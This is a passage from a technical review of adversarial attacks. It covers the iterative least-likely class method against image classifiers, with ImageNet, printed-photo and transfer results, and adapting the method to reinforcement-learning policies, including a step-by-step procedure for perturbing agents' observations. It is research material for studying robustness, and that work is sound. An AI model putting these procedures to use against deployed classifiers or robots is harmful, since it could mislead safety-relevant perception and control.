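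The target's rank mattered much less in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Their attack computes an image on an ensemble of other models, tests it on the victim model, and uses the victim's output to adjust the weight of each model in the ensemble. It reached the runner-up class for all 100 images with an average of 1.02 queries, and the competition's assigned target for all 100 with an average of 1.64. For the least likely class, it succeeded on 97 images and averaged 2.20 queries. The order of difficulty is the same as in Zhao and colleagues' results, but the success rates differ by only three images. Cai and colleagues call the least likely class the "hardest" target, but they tested only three targets per image, too few to establish this.

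The target class also affects the outcome regardless of its rank. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and tests them on other classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack made a ResNet classifier output the target class in 95.3% of cases when the target was "bicycle" but in only 14.6% when it was "road". Across five networks, the rate was at most 26.5% for "road" and at least 85.0% for "bicycle". The paper attributes this to classifiers recognising some classes by features such as colour or broad, smooth patterns, which are difficult to imitate with a small perturbation. The least-likely rule does not control for this, so if a model ranked "road" last for a large share of its images, the measured success rate would depend heavily on that one class.

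### Random targets and current practice

A random target usually avoids the sled-dog problem too. If 20 of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes closely resemble the true one, a random choice picks one of them only 2% of the time. The least likely class is a repeatable choice and, on average, a harder target to reach. Zhao and colleagues' logit attack succeeded 71.0% of the time when the target ranked 500th, about the average for a random wrong class, and 52.8% of the time when it ranked last. For adversarial training, the two rules seem to work about equally well. Kurakin and colleagues compared several one-step attacks as sources of training images and got the best test accuracy from the least likely class and from random targets.

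Attack research in 2025 and 2026 has no standard rule for choosing the target class. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) still targets the least likely class, while *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses a fixed list of classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) nearly reverses Kurakin and colleagues' rule by settling on the wrong class that is currently most likely. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports separate results for random targets and the "most difficult" ones.

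Researchers testing a defended model have more reason to look for the easiest error to cause. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* normally scores only the 100 classes in which the model has the most confidence, then targets the highest-scoring ones. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a network trained to resist attacks more than doubled the number of gradient calculations, but the network still classified 59.84% of images correctly, the same share as when the attack scored only 100 classes.

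## What the attack achieves on image classifiers

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested the attack on Inception networks in three settings: on the network used to compute the adversarial images, on photographs of printed images, and on other networks. In all three, they counted any wrong answer as a success and didn't report how often the classifier chose the least likely class, so their success rates are upper limits on how often the attack reached its target.

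### Attacking the network directly

The main test, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and an undefended Inception v3 network. Kurakin and colleagues report top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the network's first answer is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the percentage for which one of its first five answers is correct.

| Attack | Accuracy | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
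|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative least-likely class | top-1 | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative least-likely class | top-5 | 94.1 | 49.3 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Basic iterative | top-1 | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative | top-5 | 94.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| One-step least-likely class | top-1 | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One-step least-likely class | top-5 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.2 |

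At ε = 2, the rule for the number of steps gives 2.5, so the attack takes two or three steps. It changes no pixel value by more than two brightness levels, yet it reduces top-1 accuracy from 78.3% to 23.3%. At ε = 16, the network classifies 0.7% of the images correctly, or about 350 out of 50,000.

The one-step version is almost as damaging at ε = 2 but gains very little from a larger ε, because the single gradient it computes at the clean image is a poor approximation of how the loss changes farther away.

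At ε = 2, the smallest budget, the least-likely class method causes more errors than the basic iterative method, but it leaves the correct class among the top five more often, for 49.3% of images compared with 43.1%. Raising the target class's probability may only push the correct class down to second or third place.

Kurakin and colleagues tested budgets up to ε = 128 in their earlier paper. The fast gradient sign method roughly halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then changed little up to ε = 32 and fell almost to zero by ε = 128, where the noise also makes the images unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method was more effective than the fast gradient sign method below ε = 48, but did not improve at larger budgets.

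### Why the basic iterative method levels off

Kurakin and colleagues report this levelling off without explaining it, but the top-5 figures offer a clue. At ε = 16, the basic iterative method leaves 25.9% of images correctly classified and only another 2.9% with the correct class in second to fifth place. Most images are either still classified correctly or have the correct class outside the top five, so a larger budget does not seem to gradually push the remaining images towards misclassification.

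One possible cause is rounding. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a class y as

∇ₓJ(X, y) = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

where p is a probability and z a logit. In an untargeted attack, y is the true class. If the network is almost certain of that class, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image does not move, and the next step starts from the same place with the same result.

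The least-likely class method does not have this problem at the start because its target has a probability near zero, so the factor 1 − p_y is close to one.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that another group had trained to resist attack. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which makes the network less certain, made the attack much more effective. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner had already found that gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic when they attacked distilled networks, whose training produces very large logits. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) counted zero gradients over 20 steps of projected gradient descent and traced them to the same limited precision.

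But rounding to zero does not fit Kurakin and colleagues' results very well. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient at the clean image, where the basic iterative method also starts. If that gradient were zero for a quarter of the images, the fast method would leave them unchanged at any budget, and accuracy could not have fallen almost to zero at ε = 128. Inception v3 is also usually trained with label smoothing, which discourages the near-certain predictions that would make the gradient round to zero.

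A gradient can also be inaccurate without being zero. Yu (2025) analyses such errors separately for targeted and untargeted attacks in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, and identifies rounding and underflow (when a number becomes too small to represent) as key contributors. If p_y rounds to one while the other probabilities remain above zero, the formula loses the term that lowers the true class's logit. The attack would still take full-sized steps, but in a poor direction. Label smoothing makes this less likely too, so the cause of the levelling off remains uncertain.

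The update rule does not appear to be at fault. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran essentially the same untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and only ten steps, and it caused errors on 99.6% of 1,000 images. The difference must come from the network or from implementation details.

### Printing and photographing the images

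An attacker often cannot feed exact pixel values to a classifier, for example when the target is a robot that sees through a camera. To test whether adversarial images still cause errors when photographed, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a mobile phone, and cropped the photos automatically using QR codes in the corners. They held the phone by hand in normal indoor light, pointed roughly straight at the page, and didn't carefully control the distance or angle. They also didn't try to make the attacks more durable, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve.

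They introduced the destruction rate to measure how many attacks a transformation undoes:

d = (images classified correctly when clean, wrongly when attacked, and correctly again after the transformation) / (images classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked)

If an attack fools the classifier on 80 images and the classifier gets 60 of them right after they are photographed, the destruction rate is 75%. The rate excludes images that the classifier gets wrong even when clean.

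Each experiment used 102 images. In the average case, Kurakin and colleagues chose them at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked, giving its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8 and ranking the true class outside the top five. This represents an attacker who can try many pictures on the computer and print only the most promising. The table gives percentages for ε = 16, and its accuracy figures are top-1 accuracy in the average case.

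| Method | Accuracy, attacked files | Accuracy, attacked photos | Accuracy, clean photos | Destruction rate, average | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Basic iterative | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 87.5 |

The least-likely class method leaves almost no image correctly classified in digital form, but it is the least harmful of the three methods once the images are printed and photographed. At ε = 16, accuracy on its photographed images is 60.0%, 11 points below accuracy on photographs of the clean images, while the fast gradient sign method lowers accuracy by 43 points. At ε = 4, the least-likely class method lowers accuracy by only one point, from 76.8% to 75.8%.

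The destruction rates are not a perfectly fair comparison, because each covers only the images on which that method had fooled the classifier. The fast gradient sign method succeeds on fewer images, and these may be ones that the classifier already recognised less securely. The accuracy figures for the photographs do not have this problem, and they put the methods in the same order. With about 100 images per experiment, the large differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences could be, such as the one between the least-likely class method's destruction rates of 90.3% at ε = 4 and 82.1% at ε = 2.

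Prefiltering, which should help an attacker, helped with the fast gradient sign method but raised the destruction rate for both iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that printing and photography destroy.

The choice of images may also have contributed. Among the prefiltered images at ε = 16, the classifier recognised 95.8% of the clean photographs in the least-likely class experiment but 81.8% in the fast gradient sign experiment. The iterative attack can fool the classifier even on pictures that the classifier recognises very confidently, and these are the most likely to be classified correctly again once the perturbation is damaged.

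Kurakin and colleagues then tested simpler transformations separately, on 1,000 images with ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, destroying less than 5% of successful attacks by the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods and less than 20% of those by the least-likely class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of successful attacks by the iterative methods. No transformation destroyed every attack. The fast gradient sign method again produced the most durable images and the least-likely class method the least durable.

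### Trying the images on other networks

Kurakin and colleagues found the same order when they tested transferability. They trained four networks separately: two copies of Inception v3 that started from different random weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. They used one network to create adversarial versions of 1,000 images, then tested those versions on another network. The transfer rate is the percentage of adversarial images misclassified by the source network that the other network also misclassifies.

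The transfer rate between the two ordinary copies of Inception v3 at ε = 16 was 56% for the fast gradient sign method, 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely class method. Examples from the least-likely class method transferred at most 15% of the time between any two of the four networks. The two ordinary copies have the same architecture and training data, so most of what the attack exploits must depend on the particular weights that training produced.

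Even a 13% rate matters when an attacker can try many images, and the rate rises with the budget. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of attacks that succeeded on the source network by less than 1%, but increased the number that transferred by more than 20%.

The transfer rate leaves out failed attacks, so Kurakin and colleagues also report the error rate over all attacked images. It was 52% for the fast gradient sign method, 51% for the basic iterative method and 32% for the least-likely class method. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the least-likely class method raised the error rate by only about 10 percentage points.

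### Whether the attack overfits one network

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods transfer poorly because they overfit the perturbation to one network's exact parameters. They say they did not study this possible explanation further. Overfitting would also account for the similar order in the camera tests, since a camera changes what the network computes from the original pixels.

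Unlike the fast gradient sign method, the least-likely class method takes repeated steps and aims at a particular class. The basic iterative method helps separate the effects of these two differences because it takes repeated steps but has no particular target. Adding the steps lowers the transfer rate from 56% to 46%, and aiming at the least likely class lowers it further to 13%. In the error rates over all images, the steps make almost no difference (52% against 51%), while the target lowers the rate by 19 points. Overfitting through repetition therefore cannot fully explain the lower transfer. In the photographs, the steps and the target each account for roughly half of the increase in the destruction rate.

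The toy classifier suggests why the target matters so much. A push towards "plane" that fell short only made "dog" more likely. Similarly, an image that reaches the least likely class on the source network may fall short of it on another network, where the perturbation does little to cause any other mistake. An untargeted attack moves the image away from the correct class, so it can succeed by causing whichever error the second network makes most easily.

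Later evidence does show that repeated steps can reduce transferability. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the basic untargeted iterative attack made its source network, a ResNet-50, misclassify 99.6% of images, but made VGG-16, another image classifier, misclassify only 36.5%. The fast gradient sign method's success rates were 49.2% on the source network and 54.6% on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues also attribute the iterative attack's weaker transfer to overfitting.

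Their results also show that an attack can succeed at a high rate on both networks. Momentum, which makes each step depend partly on earlier gradients, raised the iterative attack's success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%. MEF, which samples gradients around the current image and looks for a region where the loss stays high, had success rates of 99.3% on the source network and 95.3% on VGG-16. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient, reached 99.8% and 98.8%. These attacks are still iterative, but each step relies less on the source network's response to one exact image.

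Some transfer results may overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which would be rounded if the images were saved in a standard format. They recommend saving the images before testing them. Kurakin and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by changing pixel values in steps of one whole level, though JPEG compression can still undo many of their attacks.

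### Reaching the chosen class on another network

The transfer results so far count any error as a success. Making a second network output the attacker's target class is much harder, and for several years attacks rarely managed it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports a test in which one competing team ran ten-step targeted attacks on single networks and tried 1,000 images on others. The attacks lowered the other networks' accuracy but almost never made them output the target class.

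Zhao and colleagues showed that targeted attacks transferred poorly partly because they were stopped too early. Untargeted attacks reach their best transfer rate within a few steps, while targeted ones need many more. Zhao and colleagues' logit attack, computed on ResNet-50 with ε = 16, made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 29.3% of images after 20 steps, 63.3% after 100 and 72.5% after 300. With cross-entropy loss, the rate rose only from 26.9% to 42.6% over the same range.

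This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more steps always mean more overfitting. But Zhao and colleagues' attack also resizes the image randomly, which discourages the perturbation from depending on exact pixel positions. They found that random resizing made a large difference to targeted transfer, while momentum alone made little.

Targeted attacks transferred poorly both to and from Inception v3. The same 300-step logit attack, computed on ResNet-50, made Inception v3 predict the target class for only 9.4% of images. Attacks computed on Inception v3 succeeded on other architectures for at most 5.3% of images. Kurakin and colleagues may therefore have chosen an unusually unfavourable type of network for transfer, although they tested transfer only within the Inception family.

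Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service, using images computed on four networks together. The target label appeared among the labels returned for 18 of 100 images, and the correct label disappeared for 51. The service can return up to ten labels, so it is easier for the target to appear among them than to rank first.

Since then, researchers have improved both the source network and the attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that light adversarial training of the source network usually makes attacks computed on it transfer better. The logit attack, computed on a ResNet-50 trained this way, made Inception v3 predict the target class for 26.1% of images. Adding a fine-tuning stage that averages its intermediate results raised this to 34.2%.

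Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark gives higher figures. The table shows the percentage of attacks crafted on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16, that produced the target class. ViT is a vision transformer, an architecture quite different from ResNet and Inception.

| Attack | Main idea | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | raise the target's logit | 19.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
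| Everywhere | attack many regions of the image | 44.5 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| CFM | mix in features of clean images | 46.9 | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| M3D | train a generator to produce the perturbations | 59.0 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
| L2T | learn which transformations to use at each step | 79.4 | 41.5 | 0.2 |

The logit attack's 19.4% is about twice Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same pair of architectures, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Image sizes and step sizes differ, and Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights that are harder to attack. Within their benchmark, the gain over the logit attack is large. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the strongest attack based on transforming the input, but in their results L2T does much better on every ordinary network except the source, where both succeed on almost every image.

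These attacks use the target classes that the dataset assigns, rather than the least likely ones. Success rates for the least likely class would probably be lower, since Zhao and colleagues' rates fell with less likely target classes.

It is still much harder to make defended networks output the target class. With four of the five defences in the benchmark, every attack in the table succeeds on less than 4% of images, and the 0.2% on the adversarially trained network is two images in 1,000. OPS appears to be an exception, with 45.2% on that network but only 27.3% on the undefended Inception v3. The 45.2% needs independent confirmation because it may count all errors instead of only those that reach the target. Even weak untargeted attacks make the same network misclassify about 40% of images.

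## From class probabilities to action distributions

For a policy that picks from a fixed list of actions, much of the attack stays the same when actions replace classes, because the policy has the same kind of output as an image classifier. But observations have no correct labels, and some agents output Q-values instead of probabilities. If an action is a point in a continuous range or a sequence of several symbols, it may also be unclear which action is the least likely.

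### Attacking without a correct label

The fast gradient sign method raises the loss for the true class, which the attacker gets from the dataset. An observation in a game has no such label. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that nobody tells an agent which action to take, and it learns from reward which actions work.

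Huang and colleagues use the policy's own output instead. They assume that the policy plays well and treat its most likely action, a*, as the correct one:

a* = argmax_a π(a|s)

J(s, a*) = −log π(a*|s)

s′ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛJ(s, a*))

Here, s is the observation and s′ is the altered version that the agent sees. The attack makes the agent less likely to take the action it would otherwise favour. If that action is a mistake, the attack may help the agent.

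In a footnote, Huang and colleagues credit this idea to a technique for attacking image classifiers without the true label. They cite *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, in which Kurakin and colleagues recommend this technique to prevent label leaking. The same paper also describes the iterative least-likely class method, which is a different technique. Huang and colleagues chose a one-step attack because it needs little computation, a choice they call common practice in exploratory research.

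The least-likely class method does not use the true label, so the attacker only has to replace the least likely class with the least likely action.

### Turning Q-values into probabilities

Written as a distribution, a DQN's policy gives the action with the highest Q-value a probability of one and all others zero. A small change to the observation usually leaves these probabilities exactly as they were. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero for almost all inputs, and the attacker can't tell which way to move the pixels. Huang and colleagues solve this by applying softmax to the Q-values:

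π_T(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The temperature T controls how evenly softmax spreads the probability, and Huang and colleagues set it to 1. Only the attacker uses these probabilities; the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose an agent can move up, stay or move down, with Q-values of 10, 9 and 2. The last two columns of the table show gradient-based estimates of how much the loss for an action changes when that action's Q-value rises by one.

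| T | Up | Stay | Down | Change in the loss for "up" | Change in the loss for "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | −0.0005 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0002 | −0.27 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.384 | 0.191 | −0.058 | −0.081 |

"Down" is the least likely action at every temperature T, because dividing the Q-values by a positive number and taking exponentials both preserve their order. Changing T therefore can't change the target. For the same reason, a Q-network's least likely action is always the one with the lowest estimated value, which need not be true of a policy network.

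The temperature changes the gradient. At T = 0.1, the loss for the most likely action, "up", is almost flat, so an attack on that action has little gradient to follow. The loss for the least likely action, "down", is steep, so an attack that targets it still has a clear gradient.

Gradient-sign steps ignore the overall size of the gradient, but T can also change its signs. For an action a, the gradient is:

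∇ₛJ(s, a) = (1/T) · [Σ_b π_T(b|s) ∇ₛQ(s, b) − ∇ₛQ(s, a)]

The sum weights each action's gradient by its probability. For example, brightening a pixel by one unit might raise the Q-value of "up" by 1, lower that of "stay" by 2 and leave "down" unchanged. For the target "down", this pixel's entry in the gradient is 0.731 − 2 × 0.269 = 0.19 at T = 1, so the attack darkens the pixel. At T = 10, "stay" is almost as likely as "up", so the entry becomes (0.425 − 2 × 0.384)/10 = −0.03 and the attack brightens the pixel.

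A temperature of 1 can also have different effects in different games. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the Q-values by ten, which has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing the temperature by ten.

### The least likely action as a target

Lin and colleagues argue that an attack on an agent succeeds to the extent that it reduces the agent's reward, so the attacker should look for the action that loses the most reward. They use the agent's least preferred action as a proxy for that action. Kurakin and colleagues chose the same kind of target for a different reason, which was to cause errors between dissimilar classes. Lin and colleagues cite the first of Kurakin and colleagues' papers for its physical-world results and as an example of an attack method, but they don't credit it for their choice of target.

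They also used a different algorithm to reach the target. Instead of gradient-sign steps, they chose the attack that Carlini and Wagner had developed, because it could break several existing defences. It searches for a change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

D(s, s + δ) + c · f(s + δ)

D measures the size of the change. The penalty f measures how far the target's score falls below the highest other score, and is zero once the target's score is the highest. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and the attacker tries several values. The attack therefore looks for the smallest change that reaches the target, with no budget fixed in advance.

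Lin and colleagues measure D by the largest change to any input value and stop the optimiser once D falls below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is about 1.8 brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale, slightly less than the smallest budget in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

### Which parts other attacks adopted

Other researchers combined these components differently. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, applies Carlini and Wagner's optimiser to Q-networks but requires only that the agent's best action change to any other action. Korkmaz describes Kurakin and colleagues' iterative method using the formula that raises the loss, as in the basic iterative method. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same formula. It also describes a variant for policies that adds momentum, computes the gradient at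 a point slightly ahead of the current one, and takes steps of a fixed Euclidean length instead of using the gradient's signs.

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) compares two attacks based on projected gradient descent. Max_PGD lowers the probability of the most likely action, as Huang and colleagues do. Min_PGD moves the policy towards the action with the lowest Q-value, a target taken from earlier work such as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

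| Attack | Action in the loss | What happens to its probability | How the attack searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | most likely | falls | one gradient-sign step |
| Max_PGD | most likely | falls | projected gradient descent |
| Lin and colleagues | least likely | rises | Carlini and Wagner's optimiser |
| Min_PGD | lowest Q-value | rises | projected gradient descent |
| Iterative least-likely class method, adapted | least likely | rises | repeated gradient-sign steps from the clean observation |

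Of the four published attacks in the table, Min_PGD is the closest to the full method. If the victim's action distribution is a softmax over its Q-values, the lowest-value action is also the least likely, so the two attacks differ only in details such as the starting point and step size. If the victim has a separate policy network, the two attacks can target different actions, and Min_PGD requires Q-values that the attacker may not have.

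The 2022 paper proposes an attack that avoids this requirement. It proves that an optimal policy and its Q-values satisfy a softmax relation, so the attacker can use the policy's probabilities in place of the Q-values. As the policy becomes deterministic, this attack turns into Min_PGD. The proof applies only to an optimal policy, and a trained network may be far from optimal.

### The full method for a policy

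For a policy with a fixed list of actions, the attacker repeats the following procedure at every time step t:

1. Take the true observation sₜ and compute the action distribution π(·|sₜ). For a Q-network, use softmax with a chosen temperature.
2. Select the least likely action, a_LL = argmin_a π(a|sₜ), and keep it as the target for the rest of this time step.
3. Start from the true observation, s′₀ = sₜ, and repeat for N steps: s′ₙ₊₁ = Clip_{sₜ,ε} { s′ₙ − α · sign(∇ₛJ(s′ₙ, a_LL)) }, where J(s, a) = −log π(a|s).
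4. Show the agent s′_N instead of sₜ. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves on from its true state, and the attacker starts again with the next observation.

Step 3 uses Kurakin and colleagues' update for images, with an action in place of the class. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, ε and α must be divided by 255, and clipping must keep the values between 0 and 1. If the inputs are sensor readings, clipping should keep each reading within its sensor's valid range. With only two actions, as with two classes, this attack takes the same steps as one that lowers the most likely action's probability.

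Partial success can matter more against a policy than against a classifier. If an attack raises the target action's probability from 0.01 to 0.30, an agent that samples its actions from the policy's distribution will take that action 30% of the time. An agent that always picks its most probable action won't take the target action unless the attack makes it the most probable, although an attack that falls short of this may still cause a different error.

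The method requires a lot of computation for a long task. With Kurakin and colleagues' rule, a budget of 16 brightness levels takes 20 gradient computations per observation, or 20,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps. An attacker working in real time must also finish the computations for each observation before the agent acts.

Huang and colleagues' Atari agents see the last four screens together, so the same screen appears in four successive observations. The procedure above computes a new change for each observation and may alter that screen in four different ways. An attacker who can rewrite the network's input can do this, but one who can only alter the incoming picture can change only the newest screen and has to leave the earlier changes as they are.

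Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attack DreamerV3, an agent that updates an internal state with each image and chooses its actions from that state. They report that this memory dilutes isolated changes, which weakens attacks that treat each image separately. The memory also complicates the choice of target, because it contains the effects of earlier attacks even when the current image is clean. The action that now ranks last may therefore differ from the one that would rank last in an undisturbed run.

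### Actions in a continuous range

A robot's policy often outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution for each movement. If the action can be any real number, no action is least likely and the argmin is undefined, because the probability density keeps falling towards zero on both sides of the mean without reaching a minimum.

Limiting the range gives the rule an answer. A Gaussian's density falls with distance from the mean, so its lowest point is the end of the range that lies farther away. For a steering command between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0.2, the ends are 1.2 and 0.8 away from the mean, and the least likely action is −1. When the standard deviation is fixed, the loss for this target is

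J(s′, −1) = (μ(s′) + 1)² / (2σ²) + constant

Lowering this loss moves the mean towards −1. If the policy controls several values independently, such as steering and speed, the rule picks the farther end of each range.

This answer depends on how the policy keeps its actions within the range. If the policy samples from the full Gaussian and clips values below −1 to −1, the action −1 has the probability of that whole tail, while any exact value inside the range has probability zero. So the rule has to use the density before clipping. Some policies instead use the tanh function to squash an unbounded value into the range. The density then falls to zero at both ends, and the rule produces a tie between them.

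The rule is also unstable near the centre of the range, where a mean of 0.01 makes −1 the target and a mean of −0.01 makes it +1. If a policy is steering almost straight ahead, the target may switch sides from one moment to the next, so that successive errors partly cancel.

Work on continuous control often drops the idea of a target action. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) use "opposite attack" both for lowering the probability of the most likely action and for raising that of the least similar one. They describe Lin and colleagues' attack as the second kind. For a continuous policy, their version moves the mean action as far as possible from its original value. If the policy is Gaussian, they divide the squared distance by the variance, so a given shift counts for more when the policy's actions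 vary little.

### Actions made of several tokens

Some policies output an action as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. For a robot arm, one token might stand for the arm's movement and the next for its grip. Each token has a least likely value, but combining them doesn't necessarily give the least likely sequence, because the probabilities for one token can depend on the tokens before it.

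Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is C with probability 0.99 or D with probability 0.01. After B, it is C with probability 0.3 or D with probability 0.7. The four sequences have these probabilities:

| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.6 × 0.99 | 0.594 |
| A, D | 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B, C | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.120 |
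| B, D | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.280 |

The policy normally outputs A, C. An attacker who picks the least likely token at each position in that output gets B, D, which is the second most likely sequence. Choosing B first and then the least likely token after B gives B, C, with a probability of 0.120. Neither method produces the least likely sequence, A, D, because it begins with the more likely first token.

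If the policy chooses its tokens independently, picking the least likely token at each position gives the least likely sequence. Otherwise, the attacker has to search. With seven tokens and 256 options for each, there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ sequences, too many to check one by one. The attacker can use an approximate search or build the target one token at a time, but a paper should state which method it used, because the resulting targets can be very different. The loss for a target sequence is the sum of −log p over its tokens, with each probability conditioned on the earlier target tokens.

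### Attacking the whole distribution

An attacker can avoid choosing a target action by making the attacked distribution as different as possible from the clean one. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_a π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π(a|s′)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it becomes large when the attack makes a previously likely action very unlikely. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which uses this divergence to attack policies and requires no Q-values. *CIVA* describes the attack as repeated gradient-sign steps that increase the divergence, each followed by a projection back into the perturbation budget.

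The idea also appears in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, alongside the technique in Huang and colleagues' footnote. Kurakin and colleagues suggest maximising the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked distributions as another way to avoid using the true label, and they credit earlier work for this method. This is equivalent to maximising the KL divergence, because the two quantities differ only by the entropy of the clean distribution, which the attack can't change.

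The KL attack works for continuous actions too. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, the divergence is

KL = (μ′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

where μ′ is the mean under attack. This is half of the quantity that Xiong and colleagues maximise for Gaussian policies, so their opposite attack and the KL attack have the same goal when the standard deviation is fixed.

Unlike the least-likely class method, the KL attack can't start from the clean observation. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-sign step leaves the observation unchanged. Attackers therefore need to add a small random change first. The pseudocode in *CIVA* starts the MAD attack without one. In practice, rounding errors may make the gradient nonzero, but they would then determine the direction of the first step.

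The starting point also affects where the attack ends up. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the mean to −0.3 or to 0.7 gives the same divergence of 0.5. The KL attack tends to continue in whichever direction the random start favours, while the least-likely rule always pushes the mean towards −1.

### A 2025 attack on policy distributions

In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks based on a single action are particularly weak for continuous control. In the version of projected gradient descent that they criticise, the attacker draws one action from the clean policy and one from the attacked policy, then increases the squared difference between them. The gradient therefore depends partly on which actions are sampled. A policy can also compensate by choosing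 a neighbouring action that works almost as well.

Their attack, DAPGD, compares the whole distributions using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little they overlap:

BD = −ln ∫ √(π(a|s′) π(a|s)) da

The attack starts from a small random change and takes 50 or 100 gradient-sign steps. The published pseudocode appears to have an error in the clipping step. It adds the clipped change to the attacked observation instead of the clean one, which would enlarge the change rather than limit it.

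Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on simulated racing cars that choose a speed and a steering angle. On a task that rewards driving in a circle, the average reward was 42.1 without an attack, 40.9 under projected gradient descent with 100 steps, 33.8 under TPGD, and 33.5 under DAPGD. The difference between projected gradient descent and DAPGD supports the argument for using the whole distribution. But TPGD was designed for classifiers and maximises the KL divergence, so most of DAPGD's advantage over projected gradient descent on this task doesn't seem to depend on the Bhattacharyya distance.

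On another task, Duan and colleagues found that the Bhattacharyya distance produced lower rewards than the KL divergence and two other measures. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, however, the Bhattacharyya distance is (μ′ − μ)² / (8σ²), a quarter of the KL divergence, so the gradients have the same signs and the two attacks take identical steps from the same starting point. The choice of measure can matter only if the policy's standard deviation changes with the observation. Otherwise, the reported advantage must come from chance or differences in implementation.

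### What a large change in the distribution means

A large change in the action distribution doesn't always change what the agent does. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to ordinary distances between distributions in *Minimalistic Attacks*, and it applies equally to the KL divergence. Suppose a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the agent always takes the most likely one. An attack that changes them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 produces a divergence of 1.69 but only raises the probability of the action the agent was already taking. Changing them to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 produces a divergence of 0.007, yet the agent takes a different action.

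Qu and colleagues instead maximise the probability of the best alternative minus that of the original action:

max_{a≠a*} π(a|s′) − π(a*|s′)

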